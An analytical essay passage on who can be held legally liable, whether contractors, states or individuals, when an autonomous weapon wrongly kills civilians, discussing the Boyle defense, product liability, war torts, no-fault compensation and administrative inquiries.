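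A defendant with an immunity is entitled to avoid trial and can appeal at once if a judge rejects its claim, while a contractor with only a defense usually has to wait until the case is over to appeal. Sacilotto, Walsh and Obermeier (2026), in *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation*, also treat *Boyle* as a defense rather than an immunity, because it depends on whether the contractor followed the specifications. They expect the ruling to expose contractors to more discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, and to give plaintiffs more leverage in settlement talks. Discovery could give the family of someone killed by an autonomous weapon access to the company's test records, which could matter to them almost as much as the verdict.

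Foreign victims can also try to avoid state law by using the Alien Tort Statute. In November 2024, in *Al Shimari v. CACI*, a Virginia jury awarded $42 million to three Iraqis who had sued the company, a supplier of interrogators, over abuse at Abu Ghraib. CACI appealed to the Fourth Circuit. Even if such verdicts survive appeal, the statute would help few victims of autonomous weapons, because it covers only a narrow set of well-established international wrongs, such as torture, and carelessly training a targeting system is not one of them. Knowingly building a weapon to attack civilians might be, but Docherty already treats that as an exception to her argument.

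### Three suits over one drone

Suppose a company sells the US Army a drone that searches an area for armored vehicles and attacks them without an operator's approval. During fighting abroad, it destroys a minibus and kills the passengers. Their relatives sue the company in an American court, and the outcome depends on what they say was wrong with the drone.

In one version of the suit, the relatives argue that the drone's threshold for attacking was too low. The Army had told the company to make the drone attack whenever its software estimated at least an 80 percent chance that a vehicle was armored. *Boyle* would probably defeat this claim, because Army officers had weighed the risk of missing tanks against the risk of hitting civilians. The company would still have to show that the drone applied the threshold correctly and that the company had shared what it knew with the Army. It would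 lose the defense if its own tests had shown that the software's estimates were far too confident at dusk and it had not told the Army.

In another version, the specifications required the drone to classify 95 percent of vehicles correctly in an Army test but left the company to decide how to train the software. The company used almost no images of minibuses. The relatives would compare the 95 percent target to the air conditioner's cooling capacity, because the company could have both met the target and trained the software on minibuses. The company would reply that the target was a precise specification, and that by accepting a 5 percent error rate the Army had accepted the errors.

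The company's reply works if the relatives complain that 5 percent was too high. It is much weaker if they complain of a particular gap in the training data that no officer considered, because the defense exists to protect the government's judgment. The case would be hardest if adding minibuses to the training data made the drone miss more tanks. *Boyle* protects that kind of trade-off, but only if the Army made it.

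The company would also argue that the attack was the military's own act. Thomas adopted a test from a 2021 appeals court decision, under which state law can conflict with the federal interest in combat only if "the challenged action can reasonably be considered the military's own conduct or decision". No court has settled whether an attack meets this test when a machine chose the target. The company could say that an officer decided to attack and the drone carried it out, as a guided missile would. The relatives could answer that the officer ordered an attack on armored vehicles, and that no one in the Army decided to attack a minibus.

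The relatives have the better argument, because the "challenged action" in their suit is the company's training of the software, months or years before the launch. Their argument is weaker if the Army supplied the training data or retrained the software itself. If the officer had known that minibuses used the road, the company could also argue that the launch caused the deaths. That argument would not necessarily reduce what the company owed. Alito noted that under South Carolina law Fluor might have to pay all of Hencely's compensatory damages even if the Army shared the blame.

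In the last version, the fault lies in an off-the-shelf AI model that the company built into the drone. If the Army bought the drone with the model unmodified, Scalia's example of the stock helicopters suggests that *Boyle* would not apply. This situation is realistic, since the drone in the Zaporizhzhia strike steered itself with a commercial chip. But a model is no longer a stock product once the company has retrained it to military specifications. And if the Army had tested the model, found the fault and approved it anyway, it would have made its own decision. The relatives might also sue the model's developer, which would reply that it sold a general-purpose component and had no control over its use in a weapon.

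### What a surviving suit must prove

If the relatives defeat these defenses, they must still prove their case. Human Rights Watch considers two kinds of product defect. One is a manufacturing defect, which means that the product departs from its design. Courts often infer such a defect from the failure itself. For example, brakes that work as designed do not normally fail. Docherty argues that courts could not draw this inference from a civilian's death, because international humanitarian law permits attacks on military targets that incidentally kill civilians, provided the expected harm is not excessive. The weapon may have worked as intended, or its designers may have failed to foresee the situation.

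This argument is strongest when a military target was nearby. It is weaker when a drone meant to attack only armored vehicles hits a minibus on an empty road, because something has clearly gone wrong. Even then, the victims' relatives might not be able to show a manufacturing defect. Every drone of that type carries an identical copy of the software, so a flaw from training is part of the design. A manufacturing claim would fit if the drone had a broken sensor or a corrupted copy of the software.

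Docherty also doubted that the manufacturing defect doctrine covered software, since courts had generally applied it to physical flaws. Courts have since become more willing to treat software as a product. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed from a mother who blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide. But those claims concerned the chatbot's design and warnings, so the ruling does not settle whether software can have a manufacturing defect.

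A design defect is a foreseeable and unreasonable risk that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. Some courts ask whether the product was as safe as ordinary consumers would expect, but they have found even airbags and cruise control too complicated for that test. The test is also odd for weapons, because armies buy them and the victims never chose to use them.

Other courts weigh a product's risks against its benefits. Docherty expects a manufacturer to count the protection of its own side's soldiers as a benefit, and she expects few similar weapons to be available for comparison. She adds that courts might blame the buyer for a custom-built weapon, as they have with custom-built trains and factory equipment. The lack of comparisons matters less now that such weapons exist. The relatives could also propose a modest alternative, such as the same drone with better training data,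 instead of arguing that every autonomous weapon is defective.

This analysis assumes that American product law would apply, which is doubtful for a death abroad. Alito pointed out that South Carolina courts normally use the law of the place where the injury occurred, so Afghan law might govern Hencely's claim. The Afghan civil code of 1977 requires anyone who harms another through fault to pay compensation, but gives courts little further guidance. Thomas replied that American courts have long applied foreign law, and that both sides had relied on South Carolina law.

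European law is becoming more favorable to people harmed by software. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software as a product. It also requires courts to presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. But it covers only products placed on the EU market or put into service there after December 9, 2026, so it would not apply to a drone that an American company sold to the US Army for use in Asia. It might apply to one sold to a European army if a court decided that European law governed a death on a foreign battlefield.

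The relatives could avoid some of the difficulties of a defect claim by suing for negligence, as Hencely did. They would argue that a careful company would have tested its software on ordinary traffic before selling the drone. Docherty discusses manufacturers' liability almost entirely in terms of defective products and says little about negligence. A negligence claim would still require evidence of how the company had worked. Hencely had a detailed Army report that blamed Fluor, whereas the relatives would depend on the Army to investigate its own supplier and release the findings. If the government claimed that the drone's specifications were state secrets, the company could also seek dismissal on the ground that it could not use the evidence for its *Boyle* defense.

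## Replies to the report and alternatives to lawsuits

Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force general and military lawyer at Duke University, replied directly to "Mind the Gap" a year after it came out. Docherty had written that neither criminal nor civil law "guarantees" adequate accountability for harm by autonomous weapons. In *Accountability and Autonomous Weapons*, Dunlap (2016) answers that nobody can guarantee accountability, that the law already has enough tools to impose it when appropriate, and that these weapons fall under the same law as any others. He would rather develop norms to control autonomous weapons than try to ban them.

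The point about guarantees is fair, but it does little to weaken the report's argument. Docherty concludes that civil liability in the United States would be "virtually impossible", which is a more serious problem for victims than the lack of a guarantee. Dunlap's point that the same law covers an autonomous drone and a piloted bomber is more useful to the report's critics, but it doesn't help victims, because the same immunities would then apply to both.

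### The comparison with ordinary weapons

None of the FTCA exceptions that Docherty relies on depends on how a weapon finds its target. If a pilot bombs a wedding in Yemen by mistake, the families' claim arises in a foreign country, just as it would if a drone had picked the target itself. Docherty's own cases show this. A human crew fired on Iran Air Flight 655, Mark Spelar died in an airliner, and David Boyle drowned in a helicopter. If immunity from suit were a reason to ban autonomous weapons, it would also be a reason to ban most other American weapons.

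Human Rights Watch has a reply based on criminal law. A court can at least convict a soldier who commits a crime, but there may be nobody to convict after an attack by an autonomous weapon, so immunity from civil suits matters more in that case. On this reading, the immunities explain why civil law cannot make up for the failure of criminal law, even though they are not unique to autonomous weapons.

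This reply is sound but limited, because it assumes that criminal law usually holds the human attacker responsible. It generally doesn't when the attacker made a mistake. People made the decision to fire on Flight 655, but nobody stood trial for shooting it down, and the families' suits failed as well.

### Honest mistakes

Kevin Jon Heller (2023), an international lawyer at the University of Copenhagen, goes furthest on this point, arguing that fear, anger and stress make soldiers much worse at telling friend from foe than critics of autonomous weapons assume. In one study he cites, anxious police officers made the wrong choice about whether to shoot in almost 20 percent of cases, nearly twice the rate of calm officers. In another, simulated combat with little sleep impaired the mental performance of Army Rangers and Navy SEALs more than being drunk would have.

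Such errors are rarely crimes. A soldier who destroys a vehicle genuinely believing it is an enemy tank has not committed a war crime, and neither has one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians. Heller concludes that the gap created by autonomous weapons is a concern only if it is "larger than the ones that currently exist when states use only human soldiers". He expects machines to misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do, which might make the gap smaller.

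Marta Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, concedes that a gap already exists but argues that nobody has to accept it. In her view, it persists partly because lawmakers wrote the law of war crimes mainly for intended harm, and partly because governments lack the will to address unintended harm. The word "mistake" can also hide failures throughout a targeting process in which each person relied on someone else's work and nobody feels to blame.

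Bo also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison. Good statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, and the errors of people and machines are hard to separate. Her example is Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as potential targets. One source told the magazine *+972* that officers typically spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to check that the person was male. If a strike on that basis kills the wrong person, asking whether the human or the machine made the error is artificial. Bo expects criminal law to adapt by relying less on direct intent and more on knowledge of a risk and on failures to supervise.

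Heller, in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, defends the comparison as a question of fact to be settled separately for each kind of combat, with the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon. That seems right as an answer to the claim that comparison is pointless, but his rejoinder does not return to the accountability gap. Bo's main point about the gap, that lawmakers could narrow it if they chose to, therefore stands. This point is also a problem for Human Rights Watch, because if legislators can redefine the crimes to cover reckless reliance on a machine, a ban is not the only way to restore criminal accountability.

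Still, some machine errors have no real counterpart among honest human mistakes. In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof imagines a land-based weapon, meant to protect troops, that enters a remote village and kills every man, woman and child. Soldiers who did that would almost certainly be murderers, but a malfunctioning weapon could do it without anyone having intended or foreseen it. Docherty adds that a weapon could repeat an unlawful act until someone was on notice of the problem, and that a whole fleet running the same software could make the same error.

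So her reply holds for a narrower class of cases than she had in mind. If an autonomous drone mistakes a minibus for an armored vehicle, the accountability gap is roughly the same as if a pilot had made the mistake. Autonomous weapons widen the gap when they cause massacres that a human could hardly commit innocently.

### Crootof's war torts

Crootof agrees with Docherty about criminal law. She argues that if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly, nobody can or should be criminally liable for what the weapon did. But she disagrees with Docherty about a ban, which she thinks is unlikely to succeed and might even do harm, because the weapons are so useful and may turn out to be more humane than soldiers.

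Crootof bases her argument on a difference between criminal law and tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Criminal law prohibits conduct that nobody should engage in, such as genocide or slavery. Tort law can let a dangerous but valuable activity continue while making someone pay for the injuries it causes. She compares the present with the Industrial Revolution, when machines began to injure many people whom nobody had meant to hurt, and modern tort law developed in response.

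Crootof therefore proposes that states be liable for "war torts", which she defines as serious violations of international humanitarian law that give rise to state responsibility. She also argues for strict liability, under which a victim need not prove that anyone was careless. In a footnote, she observes that writing on autonomous weapons that discusses tort law at all, including "Mind the Gap", focuses on the obstacles to enforcing it in domestic and usually American courts. A claim under her proposal would rest on international law, so the FTCA and the government contractor defense would not determine whether the state owed anything.

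A claim for harm by an autonomous weapon would still need a forum, and Crootof finds the existing ones discouraging. The International Criminal Court can order reparations only from a person it has convicted, and these cases lack a conviction. Its first reparations rulings also provided only collective remedies. The Alien Tort Statute is of limited use for events abroad, since the Supreme Court held in 2013 that claims must sufficiently "touch and concern" the United States. States can bring claims against each other, but a victim then depends on a government's willingness to take up the case. Crootof regards the institutions for holding states to account as undeveloped, and she presents autonomous weapons as a good test case for building new ones.

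Strict liability is hard to combine with her definition of a war tort, because international humanitarian law judges many attacks by what the attacker could reasonably have believed at the time. Suppose a drone destroys a minibus after its operators took every feasible precaution. The state could argue that this was an accident rather than a violation, so there was no war tort for which it could be strictly liable. The victim would then, in effect, have to argue about fault, which strict liability is meant to make unnecessary.

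A later article by Crootof, "War Torts" (2022), avoids this difficulty. She observes that the law of armed conflict has a "built-in accountability gap", whatever the weapon, and proposes that states pay for civilian harm caused by lawful as well as unlawful acts of war. Michael Reisman had suggested a similar duty nearly twenty years before her first article. The minibus victims would then be covered whether or not the attack broke the law. But widening the proposal also means accepting the objection about ordinary weapons, since the families of people killed by a pilot need the payment just as much.

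### Whether a personal gap supports a ban

Crootof builds on Docherty's concession that responsibility could fall "relatively easily" on the state that used the weapon. If the accountability gap covers only people and companies, it is fair to ask why it would justify a ban.

Human Rights Watch appeals partly to states' duty under the Geneva Conventions to prosecute grave breaches, and to victims' right under human rights law to an effective remedy. The duty to prosecute gives the argument little support because it concerns crimes, and on Docherty's own account an attack that nobody intended is not a crime. The right to a remedy supports the argument more, because it includes an investigation as well as money. But that right binds the state, which could investigate and pay without identifying a guilty individual.

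Docherty's other reasons concern the purposes of punishment. It deters others, acknowledges the wrong to the victim, and spares everyone else from collective blame, which can feed revenge and make reconciliation harder after a war. A payment from a foreign treasury does little of this, and the officials who approved the weapon may never notice the cost.

Holding the state liable may deter wrongful deaths better than punishing individual soldiers. An army decides which weapons to buy, how to test them and when to withdraw them. A lieutenant who launches one has little influence over those decisions, and imprisoning the lieutenant would not fix the software. A state that had to pay for every wrongful death would have a reason to demand better testing, provided the payments were large enough and someone could enforce them.

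The second condition is the harder one to meet. If the Zaporizhzhia strike was unlawful, Russia's responsibility is easy to state, but the families have no obvious way to collect compensation. Docherty's concession covers only assigning responsibility, not enforcing it. The better argument for her position may therefore be that state responsibility too often goes unenforced, rather than that it is the wrong kind of responsibility. That argument would support a claims process at least as much as a ban. Docherty herself concludes only that the gaps "bolster" a call for a ban that also rests on moral and technological objections.

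### Paying without fault

A no-fault scheme would compensate victims without a lawsuit. In the version Human Rights Watch considers, a victim's family would claim directly from the government that used the weapon, much as people injured by vaccines already can in the United States. Docherty raises three objections.

One objection is that few governments would agree to such a scheme. Crootof's proposal faces the same objection, and she admits that states have shown little interest in international tort liability. Environmental lawyers have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for cross-border damage, but few have entered into force. Still, political resistance is a weak reason to prefer a ban, because states have also declined to adopt one in the eleven years since "Mind the Gap" appeared.

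Docherty also argues that no-fault schemes exist to support products with clear social value, and that no one has shown autonomous weapons to have any. She writes that protecting a country's own soldiers is not a goal of international humanitarian law, and that the prospect of robots outperforming people at difficult moral judgments is unlikely and unprovable. Crootof and Heller would dispute her claim about robots' moral judgments. In any case, Docherty reads too much into the vaccine example. A government can compensate the victims of an activity without endorsing it, and tort law has long imposed strict liability on activities because they are dangerous.

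The remaining objection, that compensation is not accountability, is more serious. Docherty also applies it to strict liability, writing that strict liability would "merely produce compensation". The objection does not fully apply to Crootof's 2016 proposal. A tribunal that found a war tort would be declaring that a state had seriously violated the law, even if it named no careless official. The declaration would give the victim some of the recognition that Docherty wants. Crootof's 2022 version is more vulnerable to the objection, because a payment for lawful harm implies no wrong.

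### What the United States pays now

American practice shows that a payment can come with little recognition. Under the Foreign Claims Act of 1942, military claims commissions can compensate foreigners for accidents such as a collision with an army truck, but the Act excludes harm from combat. For combat deaths, the military can make condolence or "ex gratia" payments, which are gifts made without admission of fault. A family has no right to one and cannot challenge a refusal in court.

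The sums the military offers victims are small. On October 3, 2015, an American gunship killed 42 people at a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which the crew had mistaken for a Taliban-held building. The military offered $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each injured. The families of those killed on Flight 655 had received many times as much. At the Kunduz rate, compensating a hundred deaths would cost $600,000, which would hardly affect a decision about whether to buy a weapon.

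Congress later authorized up to $3 million a year for such payments. The Pentagon acknowledged that its operations had killed 23 civilians in 2020 but made no payments from that money that year, so a lack of funds was evidently not the obstacle. A no-fault scheme would at least make payment an entitlement rather than a gift. In her objections, Docherty somewhat understates how much that would mean to a family that now depends on a commander's goodwill.

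### Inquiries and discipline

Laura Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, thinks the debate has overlooked another kind of response, "administrative accountability", which covers the inquiries, penalties and reforms that a military or another part of government can use after a suspected violation. An inquiry suits weapons whose errors nobody intended because it does not need to prove criminal intent. It can lead to a penalty for one officer or a change in how the whole organization works. Dickinson adds that the people who run such procedures can become a group of experts inside the government who take the rules seriously and encourage others to do the same.

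The Kunduz hospital attack, which Heller attributes to biased human reasoning, led to discipline but no criminal charges. American investigators found that some of those involved had violated the law of armed conflict, but concluded that there had been no war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Sixteen service members received administrative or disciplinary penalties.

If an autonomous weapon attacked the wrong target, investigators in a similar inquiry could ask who had approved the weapon and whether anyone had skipped a test. The military could then suspend use of every weapon with the same software, which a court hearing a damages claim would be unlikely to order. An inquiry can also supply evidence for a lawsuit, as the Army's did for Winston Hencely's.

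Dickinson acknowledges the main weakness of administrative accountability, which is that it depends on officials being willing to use it. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon's investigator called it an honest mistake, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody. Victims have no control over such a process, and an army investigating its own weapon has reasons to prefer an explanation that spares both its officers and its supplier. Administrative accountability is valuable as a supplement to a claim for compensation, but it is a poor substitute for one.

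### Human Rights Watch's later position and the treaty talks

In December 2016, Human Rights Watch published "Making the Case", a 49-page rebuttal of arguments against a ban. The organization has not dropped the civil argument. *Reviewing the Record* (2019), its overview of its work for the treaty campaign, still describes "Mind the Gap" as detailing significant hurdles to personal accountability "under both criminal and civil law". That restates the conclusion but does not answer the objection that the same immunities protect a pilot.

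The organization's 2025 report repeats the complaint about accountability but accepts regulation for some autonomous weapons. Docherty had warned against regulation in 2015 because allowing even limited use would create the situations in which accountability fails. The two positions are compatible if regulation applies only to weapons under meaningful human control, because her original argument concerned weapons without such control. The 2025 report predates *Hencely* by a year, so it could not address the change in the law on contractors.

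In the United Nations talks, states have agreed on responsibility only in general terms. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, the parties to the Convention on Conventional Weapons agreed in 2019 that "human responsibility" for decisions on the use of force "must be retained". The principle does not specify which human is responsible, so a government could satisfy it by naming the commander, the programmer or the official who approved the purchase, and each of them could blame the others.

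In 2022 the experts conducting the talks also recognized that a state is internationally responsible for wrongful acts involving these weapons. That responsibility includes a duty to make reparation, but the experts created no new way for a victim to enforce it. When states agreed in November 2026 to spend two years "elaborating" an instrument, they still had no binding text on who would pay. The instrument could give victims a direct claim against the state that launched the weapon, but the fate of the environmental liability treaties suggests that many governments would refuse to ratify it.
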